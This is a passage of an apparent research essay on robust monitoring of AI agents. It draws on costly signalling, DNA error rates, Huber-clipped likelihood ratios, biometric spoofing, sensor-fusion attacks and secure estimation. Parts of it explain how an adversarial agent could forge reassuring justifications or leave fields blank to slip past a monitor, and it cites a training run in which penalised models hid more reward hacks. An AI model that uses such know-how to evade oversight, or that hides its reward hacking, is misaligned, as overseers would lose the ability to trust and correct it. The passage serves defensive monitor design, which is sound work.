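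Lachmann and colleagues' real example is the black bib of male sparrows, which indicates how well a bird fights. A bib takes little energy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. These attacks deter exaggeration because a sparrow can check the claim by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a peacock's genes before choosing a mate, so the peacock's signal has to be costly in itself. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to need costly signals when they deal with each other only once, when nobody can verify the claim, and when the gain from deception exceeds the expected punishment.

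For an overseer, this means that both the effort of forging a signal and the expected penalty deter an adversary. The expected penalty is the chance that someone checks the claim, multiplied by what the adversary loses if it turns out to be false. A justification that cites a specific approval and its date is better evidence than a general assurance, provided someone sometimes looks the approval up. But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. An agent that plans one very valuable bad action and then has no further use for its reputation is in much the same position as the liar in a one-time deal. Checkers' mistakes also matter. In the model of Lachmann and colleagues, receivers who sometimes misread honest signals also punish honest signallers, who would otherwise face no penalty.

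### DNA matches and clipped ratios

The formula for a forged reading also appears in forensic science, where the cause is accident. Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene. Let m be the probability that an unrelated person has the same profile by coincidence, and e the probability that the laboratory reports a match between two profiles that differ. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio of its report is

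1 / (e + (1 − e)m).

The denominator is q + (1 − q)p with other letters. However rare the profile is, the ratio can't exceed 1/e.

Suppose the DNA profile occurs in one person in a billion, and the police found the suspect by searching a database, so the odds of guilt before the match were only 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory makes no errors, the match raises them to a million to 1. If it reports a false match in one of every 10,000 comparisons of different profiles, they rise to only about 10 to 1. If it does so in one of every 100, the suspect is probably innocent. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape partly because of such an error, a misread DNA test, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. Unlike the rate of forging, a laboratory's error rate doesn't rise when somebody would gain from an error.

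Statisticians have a general method for limiting the influence of any single reading. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, points out that one likelihood ratio close to zero or infinity can overturn a whole product of ratios. Huber therefore clips each ratio, raising any value below a limit c′ to c′ and lowering any value above a limit c″ to c″. He proves that this gives the best protection against the worst case when each observation comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one with probability ε.

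The limits follow from ε, and Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, restate the equations for them. For a signal with two readings and a small enough ε, the lower limit comes out as

c′ = (ε + (1 − ε)p) / ((1 − ε)g).

This is the forging-adjusted ratio with ε in place of q, divided by 1 − ε. The division is needed because Huber also allows for corrupted readings on good actions, such as a planted text that makes a harmless payment look suspicious. With ε at 10%, a clean justification has a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.21, and a suspicious one 5 instead of 16.

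Applying the same ε to every signal would be a mistake here, though. The ratio for an alarm from the record check would fall from 90 to 7.4, a far larger cut than for either text, because it was the most extreme. When the record check raises an alarm but both texts look clean, the estimate would then drop from 2.1% to 0.6%, so clipping would help the forger. Huber's method suits a stream of similar measurements, any of which might be corrupt. Signals that differ in how hard they are to forge need separate limits, with hardly any clipping for a record that the agent can't alter.

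Saha and Ramdas extend the method to an adversary who chooses each corruption after observing everything so far, within the limit set by ε. Their test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level fixed in advance, even if the overseer checks after every observation. That would be useful on long tasks, where false alarms add up.

### When nobody knows how often the adversary forges

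One objection is that q can't be measured. A new adversary has no record, successful forgeries go unnoticed, and testers who play the adversary may forge more or less often than a real one would. Since p and g come from counting, an engineer may reasonably hesitate to multiply them by a guess.

Leaving q out of the formula has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is also a guess, and an implausible one for text that the agent writes itself. US courts made a similar mistake with DNA evidence. Around 2000, many admitted a match only with a scientifically accepted estimate of the chance of coincidence, but juries rarely heard any figure for laboratory error, which was often far more likely.

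A rough value is often enough. In the worked example, the overseer doesn't need to know whether q is 20% or 90%, only whether it exceeds 8.6%. The two possible mistakes are also very unequal. The following table compares the original rule with the rule adjusted for joint forging at q = 0.5:

| Share of bad actions on which the adversary really forges both texts | Caught by the original rule | Caught by the adjusted rule |
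|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 48% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% |

If nobody forges, the adjustment loses about 5 of every 100 bad actions and sends 36 more harmless actions in every 10,000 to review. If the adversary always forges, omitting the adjustment loses 90 of every 100 bad actions. The adjusted rule does so well here because the adversary can't forge signal A. Without such a signal, the overseer would mostly learn from a correct value of q how uninformative the monitor is.

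Naveiro and colleagues offer a way to estimate q without a record of past forgeries. The overseer writes down ranges for what the adversary might gain, what resources forging might take and how likely the adversary thinks it is to succeed. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and works out each time whether forging would be worthwhile. The estimate of q is the share of draws in which it would be. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, use simulated attacks of this kind while training the classifier, so that it needs less computation afterwards. The estimate is only as good as the ranges, and an adversary may know an easy way to forge that the overseer never thought of. Still, an overseer can argue about whether a range is plausible and change it when new evidence comes in.

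The chance of forgery, q, can occasionally be estimated from real data. In the Google training run that penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the first figure is p and the second is q + (1 − q)p, then q is about 28%. This estimate comes from one model in one small experiment, and a model that hid its hacks on purpose might do so far more often.

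## Biometric systems attacked through one trait

Biometric locks are a good test of the theory of forged signals because researchers can make a fake fingerprint and count how often it opens the lock. A lock that checks face and fingerprint compares each with the one stored for the person the visitor claims to be. Each comparison gives a match score, where a higher score means a closer match, and the lock opens if the combined score reaches a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get in, like a monitor's miss rate. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users who are kept out, like a monitor's false alarm rate.

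### How a lock combines two match scores

Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, describes the usual rules. If s₁ is the face score and s₂ the fingerprint score, they are:

- Sum: s₁ + s₂.
- Product: s₁ × s₂.
- Weighted sum: w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with the weights that best separate genuine users from impostors in the training data.
- Likelihood ratio: the face's ratio times the fingerprint's, if the scores are independent. Here the probability for a genuine user is divided by the probability for an impostor, so a high value means that the visitor is probably genuine.

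If the designer knows the score distributions exactly, the likelihood ratio is the optimal rule, but only against impostors who present their own face and finger.

Under all four rules, a good score on one trait can offset a poor score on the other, so an impostor may not need to fake both. Designers long assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait, which would be true if each trait had to pass on its own. Akhtar found that this assumption rested on intuition, and mainly on the fact that combined systems are more accurate when nobody uses a fake. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Factor Authentication* (2025), a survey, still lists resistance to fakes as a benefit of combining traits, without adding the condition that each trait must pass on its own.

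### Perfect fakes and two remedies

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested systems that combined the scores of a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher, using either a weighted sum or a likelihood ratio. They simulated a perfect fake of one trait by replacing the impostors' scores for that trait with scores drawn from genuine users, and left the other trait's scores alone. False acceptances rose sharply under both rules. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, found that false acceptances rose dramatically whichever of the two traits they faked. They also point out that each added trait gives an intruder one more place to attack.

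Akhtar later ran the same kind of simulation on other data, with the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary impostors got in. When impostors used a perfect fake fingerprint and their own face, 95% got in under both the weighted sum and the likelihood ratio.

The 2009 paper proposes two remedies. One extends the likelihood ratio rule, which normally assumes that all impostors present their own traits. The designer first estimates what share of impostors try a fake, and how often a fake of each trait fails. The rule then works as follows:

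1. Divide the impostors who try a fake equally between those who fake the face, those who fake the fingerprint and those who fake both.
2. Use the failure rates to work out how many end up with a convincing face, a convincing fingerprint, both or neither.
3. Give a convincing fake the score distribution of genuine users, and everything else the distribution of ordinary impostors.
4. Add up the four cases in proportion to their size, and use the total as the impostor's probability in the likelihood ratio.

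The original experiments assumed that 1% of impostors try a fake, and that fakes fail 30% of the time for faces and 70% for fingerprints. It follows that 0.40% of impostors have only a convincing face, 0.13% only a convincing fingerprint, and 0.07% both. If F and P are the ordinary likelihood ratios of the face and the fingerprint, the new ratio is

F × P / (0.994 + 0.0040F + 0.0013P + 0.0007FP).

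Some invented readings show the effect:

| Face ratio F | Fingerprint ratio P | Ordinary rule | Extended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,170 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Two good matches are still strong evidence, but one excellent match no longer makes up for a bad one. An excellent face match also counts for less than an excellent fingerprint match, because the designer has assumed that faces are easier to fake. This is the general formula for forged readings, applied to two signals that are not equally hard to forge.

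The other remedy uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this fingerprint matches well" can be partly true. The system grades each trait's match score, sample quality and security in this way, then applies if-then rules to the grades to produce a single score. It could, for example, give little weight to a good match on an insecure trait when the more secure one matches badly. In experiments by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, both remedies resisted fakes better than the traditional rules.

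Both depend on knowing how secure each trait is. In *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that designers had often rated this security only as low, medium or high. They propose a measure that includes how long the trait takes to spoof, which is part of the effort needed to forge it.

### Tests with real fakes

A group at the University of Cagliari then tried real fakes. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, confirmed that a fake of one trait can be enough, but found that assuming perfect fakes can be too pessimistic. Akhtar's thesis gives detailed results. The fake fingerprints were casts in four materials, made with the owners' cooperation, and the fake faces were photographs. No available data set had fakes of both traits, so the experiments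 paired faces and fingerprints from different people at random. The table shows averages over 25 runs with latex fingerprints and photographs on a laptop screen, again with 1% of ordinary impostors getting in:

| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Accepted with fake face | Accepted with fake fingerprint | Accepted with both fakes | Accepted with perfect fingerprint (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
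| Sum | 17% | 16% | 28% | 46% | 69% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63% | 67% | 94% |
| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 65% | 68% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 65% | 66% | 95% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 1.2% | 65% | 66% | 95% |

An impostor who faked both traits did hardly better than one who faked only the fingerprint, except under the plain sum. The photographs were almost as good as perfect fakes, but they helped very little because the face matcher separated people poorly, so a good face score was weak evidence. The easiest trait to fake therefore wasn't the best target, which fits the earlier result that an adversary should look at the change in score per unit of effort.

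When the fake fingerprints were made of silicone instead of latex, the likelihood ratio rule let in 21% of impostors. The simulation, which assumed perfect fakes, gave 97%, so a designer who relied on it would have overestimated the danger more than fourfold.

Akhtar calls the extended rule significantly worse than the standard ones, but in this table its results are almost identical to those of the ordinary likelihood ratio. One likely reason is the assumption that only 1% of impostors try a fake. In the invented example with a bad face and a superb fingerprint, the extended rule still gives a ratio of 7.6 in the visitor's favour. If the designer had assumed that every impostor tries a fake, the ratio would be 0.08. The thesis also left out the sample quality scores that were part of the original rule, so this wasn't a full test of that rule.

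The extended rule did reject more genuine users at a stricter threshold, where only 0.1% of ordinary impostors got in. In tests with silicone fingerprints, it rejected 8.3% of genuine users on average, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary rule, though the figure varied widely between runs. It reduced the acceptance rate for perfect fake fingerprints, which nobody had made, from 94% to 85%, but the rate for the actual silicone fakes fell only from 10.0% to 9.6%.

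Another experiment in the thesis used silicone fingerprints, photographs on a screen and a different fingerprint matcher. The ranking of the rules depended on which trait was fake:

| Rule | Accepted with fake face | Accepted with fake fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.3% | 60% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 2.3% | 60% |
| Weighted sum | 18% | 43% |
| Sum | 23% | 1.2% |
| Product | 24% | 1.3% |

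The sum and the product probably resisted fake fingerprints because they made almost no use of fingerprints. The fingerprint scores in this experiment varied only between about 0.49 and 0.55, while the face scores ranged from about 0.4 to 1. The two rules may therefore not be the safest choices against an impostor who can pick which trait to fake.

In Akhtar's tests, impostors who faked both traits of a combined system still got in less often than impostors who faked the only trait of a single-trait system. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) also found that combined systems are generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

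### Fake strength

Real fakes are tedious to make, and the next one may be better or worse than those in the laboratory. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, therefore simulate a whole range of them with one number, the fake strength α. At α = 0 a fake scores no better than the impostor's own trait, and at α = 1 it scores like the real one. In between, the average score of the fakes is

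α × (average for genuine users) + (1 − α) × (average for impostors),

and the standard deviation follows the same formula.

They applied this to match scores from 517 people, using the likelihood ratio rule and a threshold that 1% of ordinary impostors passed. In one of the four systems they tested, more than half of impostors got in once the strength of the fake fingerprint exceeded 0.15. Fake faces raised the share of impostors who got in more gradually, but it exceeded 10% in every system when the fakes were strong enough.

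The rule is so sensitive to weak fakes because the fingerprint matcher is so accurate. Suppose impostors' fingerprint scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and genuine users' scores with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. A score of 5 is only a quarter of the way to the genuine mean, but it is about 2,000 times as probable for a genuine user as for an ordinary impostor, because ordinary impostors almost never score that high. The rule therefore treats it as excellent evidence that the visitor is genuine, even though genuine users rarely score that low. The more accurate a signal is on unforged cases, the worse this mistake can be.

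Later measurements showed that such weak fakes are realistic. Akhtar found that a strength of about 0.05 best fitted the silicone fingerprints and 0.91 best fitted the photographs shown on a screen, though strengths aren't directly comparable across traits. At a strength of 0.05, the model predicted that 78% of impostors would get in under the likelihood ratio rule, compared with 99.9% if the fakes were assumed to be perfect. The actual figure was 60%.

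Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, let the strength vary from one fake to the next, because a single value couldn't reproduce the fake fingerprints that scored unusually well. They calculated how often each kind of fake would have a strength above 0.5. For fingerprints, the figure was 0.3% for alginate, 12% for gelatin and 36% for latex. For faces, it was 90% for printed photographs and 99% for photographs on a screen, but only 0.01% for masks and for personal photographs like those an impostor might find online. A given kind of fake had similar values across different sensors, matchers and groups of users, so a designer can measure its strength once and predict its effect on other systems. This makes it easier to estimate how hard a trait is to forge.

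### What resistance costs genuine users

Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the rule and threshold that minimise

(1 − q) × (acceptance rate of ordinary impostors) + q × (acceptance rate of impostors with a fake),

where q is the share of impostors who use a fake, while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. With several kinds of fake, each has its own term.

In Akhtar's results for latex fingerprints, no setting of the likelihood ratio rule or the plain sum is both convenient and safe. If 10% of impostors use a latex fingerprint, the likelihood ratio rule lets in 7.4% of all impostors and rejects 5.5% of genuine users. With a stricter threshold, which only 0.1% of ordinary impostors pass, it lets in 5.7% of impostors and rejects 8.9% of genuine users. The plain sum at the original threshold lets in only 3.7% of impostors but rejects 17% of genuine users. At the stricter threshold,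 the sum rejects 23% of genuine users and still lets in 22% of the impostors who have a latex fingerprint.

### Adding liveness checks

A liveness check estimates whether a sample comes from a living person or from a fake. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, combined such checks with match scores in a system that used four fingerprints and a face. They replaced up to five of the samples with fakes and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common:

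| Rule | No fakes | 1 fake | 2 fakes | 3 fakes | 5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of match scores | 0% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Median of match scores | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| Median filter with liveness | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The median rule takes the middle of the five scores. With one or two good fakes, the middle score usually still comes from one of the impostor's own traits, but with three it comes from a fake, which explains the jump in the table. The median filter pairs each match score with its liveness score, finds the centre of the five pairs, discards any pair too far from it and averages the rest. When all five samples are fake, there are no real samples to compare them with, so the low error rate must come mostly from the liveness scores.

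This protection raised the error rate without fakes from 0% to about 0.5%, a much better trade-off than the plain sum gave in the latex tests. But the data covered only 85 artificial identities, and the liveness detectors had been trained on the same kinds of fakes used in the test. Wild and colleagues warn that new materials keep challenging such detectors.

How the system uses the liveness scores also matters. When Wild and colleagues rejected every attempt that contained a suspicious sample, the error rate was about 22%. Their detectors were right only about 85% of the time, and with five samples per attempt, many genuine users had at least one sample that looked fake.

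The most effective trait to fake was different here as well. Under the sum rule, a single fake face raised the error rate to 7.3%, while a single fake fingerprint raised it to only 1.2%. One reason may be that the other three fingerprints were real and still counted against the fake one.

### Leaving out a bad trait

An impostor may be able to get in without a fake if the system lets users choose which traits to present. Designers allow this because an injury or a broken sensor can make a trait unavailable. A likelihood ratio rule can then treat the missing trait as neutral, with a ratio of 1. Suppose an impostor's face has a ratio of 0.05 and their hand has a ratio of 4. Presenting both gives 0.2, the product of the two, so the impostor does better by presenting only the hand, which gives 4. Murakami and colleagues named this the modality selection attack.

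Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexibility Has a Price*, measured the risk on a data set of faces, irises and hands. An impostor had a 1.21% chance of getting in through the weakest single combination of traits, but a 4.42% chance when the system accepted any of the combinations. The increase was much smaller on a second data set, of faces and voices, which had too few people to distinguish it from chance. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the permitted combinations and the number of attempts together, so that the total risk stays below a target. An AI monitor that treats a missing justification as neutral has the same weakness, since an agent with nothing reassuring to write can leave the field blank.

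## Vehicles and devices that fuse several sensors

A self-driving car typically has cameras, radar and a laser scanner that measures distances (LiDAR). As with a biometric lock that checks several traits, some of these sensors are much easier to deceive than others. The lock's rules for combining match scores fit on one line, but in many cars a neural network combines the sensor data, and its designers may not know how much weight it gives each sensor.

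Engineers can combine sensors at two stages. In early fusion, the system merges the sensors' raw data, or features computed from them, and then makes one decision. In late fusion, it makes a decision for each sensor and then merges the decisions. In a typical example of late fusion from the review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), the camera software and the LiDAR software each draw boxes around the objects they detect, and the system treats two boxes as one object if they overlap enough. Early fusion keeps details that late fusion discards, and most current detectors merge features because this works best.

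Many researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor recommend adding others as a defence. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor hardware, explains that sensors measuring the same thing can be checked against each other as long as some remain uncompromised, and that spoofing several at once is difficult. Even motion sensors of the same kind usually resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect another. But adding sensors only helps if the rule for combining their readings lets the uncompromised sensors determine the result.

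### An altered camera image and an honest LiDAR

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with detectors that locate cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. LiDAR is the more important sensor for this task, and detectors that use only LiDAR clearly outperform those that use only cameras. LiDAR is also harder to deceive, since earlier attacks on it needed laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer, while a printed pattern can mislead a camera.

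In one study, researchers ran six camera–LiDAR detectors on 375 frames recorded by real cars. They added a pattern to the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. When the pattern was on an object, the detectors' average confidence that the object was there fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Confidence fell by between 69% and 89% for the six detectors, compared with 90% for a camera-only detector, so the accurate LiDAR data made little difference.

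Patterns on the background, such as the road, greatly reduced the accuracy of two detectors and left the other four almost unaffected. Mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. All six had the same two kinds of sensor, so the difference must come from how they process and merge the data.

In a further test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a printed pattern, and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames. With the pattern, average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. No car drove past these pedestrians, and the LiDAR data came from other people in similar positions, so the test doesn't show what a moving car would do.

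The camera was a good target despite being the less important sensor, because it takes so little effort to forge.

### One altered input out of three

When two sensors conflict, a system may not be able to tell which one is wrong, but with a third it could in principle rely on the two that agree. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether standard models do this in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They used three tasks with three inputs each: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects on the road, and judging whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive. They altered one input at a time, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. In the film reviews, they replaced one word per sentence.

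A standard model that merged features recognised 30.2% of kitchen actions with unaltered inputs and none when any one input was altered. A standard late-fusion model, which averaged the outputs of three separate networks, also fell to zero, from 27.6%.

An average can fail like this because it doesn't limit how much one input contributes. Suppose three networks score whether a pedestrian is ahead, with positive numbers meaning yes. If the two unaltered networks give +2 and the altered one gives −10, the average is −2 and the car drives on, whereas a majority vote would have stopped it. So whether one input can outweigh all the others matters more than whether a system merges its inputs early or late.

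Yang and colleagues' defence adds a small network that compares the features of the three inputs. It estimates four probabilities: that the first, second or third input is the odd one out, or that all three are consistent. The model also has four ways of merging features, three that each leave out one input and one that uses them all. Its output is

p₁ × (merger without input 1) + p₂ × (merger without input 2) + p₃ × (merger without input 3) + p₀ × (merger of all three),

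where the p's are the four probabilities. The researchers trained these new parts on both honest and altered inputs, and left the networks that extract the features unchanged.

The table compares the standard feature-merging model with the defended one. The last column gives the results for a model that never had the altered input, which are roughly the best one could expect from always identifying that input and ignoring it.

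| Task | Altered input | Standard | Defended | Without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | images | 0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions | motion | 0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Kitchen actions | sound | 0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Detecting cars | camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Detecting cars | LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Detecting cars | stereo camera depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
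| Film opinions | sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Film opinions | video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Film opinions | text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy for film opinions. The defence had little effect on accuracy when inputs were not under attack, lowering it from 93.5% to 90.6% for cars and raising it slightly for the other two. The attacks in these tests were designed with the defence in mind, which makes the results more convincing, although a more thorough attack might do better.

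The defence worked best on the road data, where all three inputs show much the same scene. The small network identified the altered input there at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where sound and images often carry different information, it did so 73% to 89% of the time, and it recognised only 67% of unaltered sets as unaltered. So a signal that repeats another can still be useful, because it makes a forgery of the other easier to notice.

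All of this assumes that the adversary alters only one input. If it altered two of the three consistently, the unaltered input would look like the false one.

### Votes instead of merged features

Some cars and laptops unlock when the owner's key or phone is nearby. Two thieves can defeat this with a relay, in which one stands near the key, the other stands near the car, and they pass the radio messages between the key and the car. As a defence, both devices can record their surroundings, and the car unlocks only if the recordings match.

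Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries*, showed that a thief with cheap equipment can change what many of these sensors record. They then altered recorded data to calculate how often a relay would succeed against two combination rules. One rule gives the features of all sensors to a single classifier. The other trains a classifier for each sensor and takes a majority vote. With sound, Bluetooth and WiFi, they found:

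| Forged sensors | Relays accepted, merged features | Relays accepted, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| sound | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Bluetooth | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| WiFi | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| sound and Bluetooth | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| sound and WiFi | 100% | 96.0% |
| Bluetooth and WiFi | 99.8% | 100% |
| all three | 100% | 100% |

The single classifier relied almost entirely on WiFi, the most informative of the three sensors, so forging WiFi was enough to defeat it. Under the vote, WiFi counts for only a third, so a relay with forged WiFi succeeds only if at least one of the other two sensors makes a mistake.

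The vote reduced accuracy when nobody forged a signal. The F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.977 to 0.925, which Shrestha and colleagues call a slight reduction. But the share of genuine users whom the system turned away rose from 1.4% to 12%, which most owners would find very annoying.

They also conclude that neither rule restores security once the adversary controls most of the sensors, but their own figures contain an exception. When the thief forged sound and Bluetooth but not WiFi, the single classifier still accepted only 3.6% of relays, while the vote accepted 96%. A vote protects against forgery of the dominant sensor by giving the weaker ones more influence, which also makes them more useful to forge. The same trade-off appeared in a system that compared altitude, humidity, temperature and carbon monoxide. The vote lowered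 the share of accepted relays from 55% to 33% with altitude forged, but raised it from 8% to 17% with only temperature forged.

A compromise is to give each group of sensors one vote. Shrestha and colleagues tried this with all seven sensors in three groups: sound, radio and the four physical measurements. When only Bluetooth was forged, the single classifier accepted every relay, the system with seven separate votes accepted 46%, and the system with three group votes accepted 37%. Forging all four physical measurements changed only one group's vote, and 10% of relays succeeded. An acceptance rate of 37% is still poor for a lock, and the data set was small, with 538 pairs of recordings.

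### A sensor whose weight changes

The weight of a sensor can also change from moment to moment. A car estimates its position from GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors, and usually gives more weight to whichever is more certain at the time. In the simplest version, with two sensors whose typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the weight of the first is

(1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose GPS has a typical error of 1 metre and LiDAR has one of 0.1 metres. GPS then has a weight of about 1% in the position estimate, so a forged GPS reading that is off by 3 metres moves the estimate by only 3 centimetres. If the LiDAR's typical error rises to 2 metres, perhaps because the road has few landmarks, the weight of GPS rises to 80% and the same forgery moves the estimate by 2.4 metres.

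Engineers generally believed that fusion could defeat forged GPS signals in practice. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, 2020) found that an adversary who waits for moments when the fusion gives GPS a large weight can take over the position estimate. In simulated attacks on six recordings of real sensor data, forged GPS alone could take the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the wrong lane at least 91% of the time. When a method prepared in advance chose the attack's settings, the success rate was lower, but still over 80% on average. Designers estimating how much harm a forged sensor can do should therefore look at the largest weight it ever receives, since the average can be very misleading.

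### How many corrupted sensors an estimate can tolerate

In January 2000 an attacker took control of valves in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage. Incidents like this led control engineers to ask when a system can work out its true state even if an adversary controls some of its sensors. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) answers this for linear systems without noise. The adversary can make up to q sensors report anything, and the system can't identify which ones.

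Their condition is that any two different states must produce different honest readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose instead that states X and Y differ on only 2q sensors, and divide these into two groups of q. If the true state is X, the adversary can make the first group report its readings for Y. If the true state is Y, the adversary can make the second group report its readings for X. The readings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell X from Y.

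For example, four thermometers measure the temperature of a tank. Two report 20 degrees and two report 30. If the adversary may control two of them, either temperature could be the true one. With a fifth thermometer, whichever temperature three of them report must be right. In general, a system with p sensors can tolerate at most p/2 − 1 corrupted ones, rounded up, which is always fewer than half. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that this maximum stays the same even if the adversary can change which sensors it controls over time.

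Many systems tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than their total number suggests. Suppose a train has three sensors for position and four for speed. Two trains moving at the same speed in different places would give different readings only on the three position sensors, so the system can tolerate only one corrupted sensor, although it has seven. Adding four more speed sensors would not raise that limit. Equivalently, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that to tolerate q corrupted sensors, a system must still be able to determine its state from the remaining sensors after losing any 2q of them.

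Fawzi and colleagues assume nothing about the adversary except the number of sensors it controls, so their guarantee holds whatever the forged readings are. But a sensor in a locked vault then counts the same as one that anyone can reach from the street.

Later work accounts for differences in how much effort it takes to attack each sensor. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) assigns each sensor an effort value and looks for the set with the lowest total whose removal leaves the state undetermined. A computer can find this set efficiently for a large class of systems. *Resilient Sensor Placement for Kalman Filtering in Networked Systems* (2020) also limits the adversary's total effort and studies which sensors it would attack.

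The argument about two halves also applies when some thermometers are harder to forge than others. Suppose three thermometers take 1 unit of effort each to forge and the other two take 20 units each. An adversary can win a simple majority vote with 3 units. The designer could instead believe whichever group of agreeing thermometers would take more effort to forge. Forging all five would take 43 units, so the adversary would have to forge a set that takes more than half of that. The easiest such set is one of the harder thermometers and two of the easier ones, which takes 22 units. This rule works only if the unforged thermometers agree exactly and the effort estimates are roughly right, and real systems seldom meet either condition.

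### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Most published attacks on vehicle sensors have not been tested on systems that fuse several sensors. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been tested on systems with sensor fusion. High success rates for the other 55 are therefore weak evidence about cars that combine several sensors.

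Fusion defeats many attacks on a single sensor. For example, if an attacker makes an object vanish from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack must also last, because cars track objects over many frames and smooth out brief errors. One earlier study found it much harder to keep up a false prediction for six frames than for one. Zhang and colleagues regard this need for continuous forgery as the main obstacle to attacks that use forged GPS signals. But they conclude that attacks designed with fusion in mind can bias the combined result.

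There is also little evidence that fusing sensors works as a defence. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found 16 that proposed defences using several sensors, often without testing them against the attack being studied. They also found that attacks on cameras tend to require less knowledge of the target than attacks on LiDAR or radar, which supports the view that camera signals are the easiest of the three to forge.

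Additional sensors don't help if one forgery reaches all of them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of electrical interference that travels along a device's wiring. This interference can affect all the redundant sensors at once, and they may then produce the same false reading.

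## Giving less weight to signals that are easy to distort

A majority vote gives every sensor the same influence, while a score lets its designer choose how much each signal counts. Economists have studied that choice for credit scores, admission tests and search rankings. In these settings, people usually shift a reading by degrees rather than turn a bad one into a perfect one, and they shift it further the more they gain by doing so. Economists call this kind of forging distortion.

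Their main finding is that a designer should react less to such a signal than the data seem to justify. The simpler rule of giving little weight to whatever is easy to distort is wrong in one important case.

### One signal

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a designer who wants a decision to match some hidden quality. Suppose a college wants to offer larger scholarships to more able applicants, but only has their test scores. Applicants can raise their scores by drilling for the test, without becoming more able. Some have more time and better tutors than others, and everyone drills more if the scholarship depends more on the score.

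Let θ be an applicant's ability, ε the ordinary noise in the test, and δ the applicant's capacity for drilling. (Frankel and Kartik's own model has no noise.) The three are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the college gives the score a weight of b, an applicant raises it by bδ. The offer is then b(θ + ε + bδ), plus a constant that makes it right on average, and its mean squared error is

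(b − 1)² + b² + b⁴.

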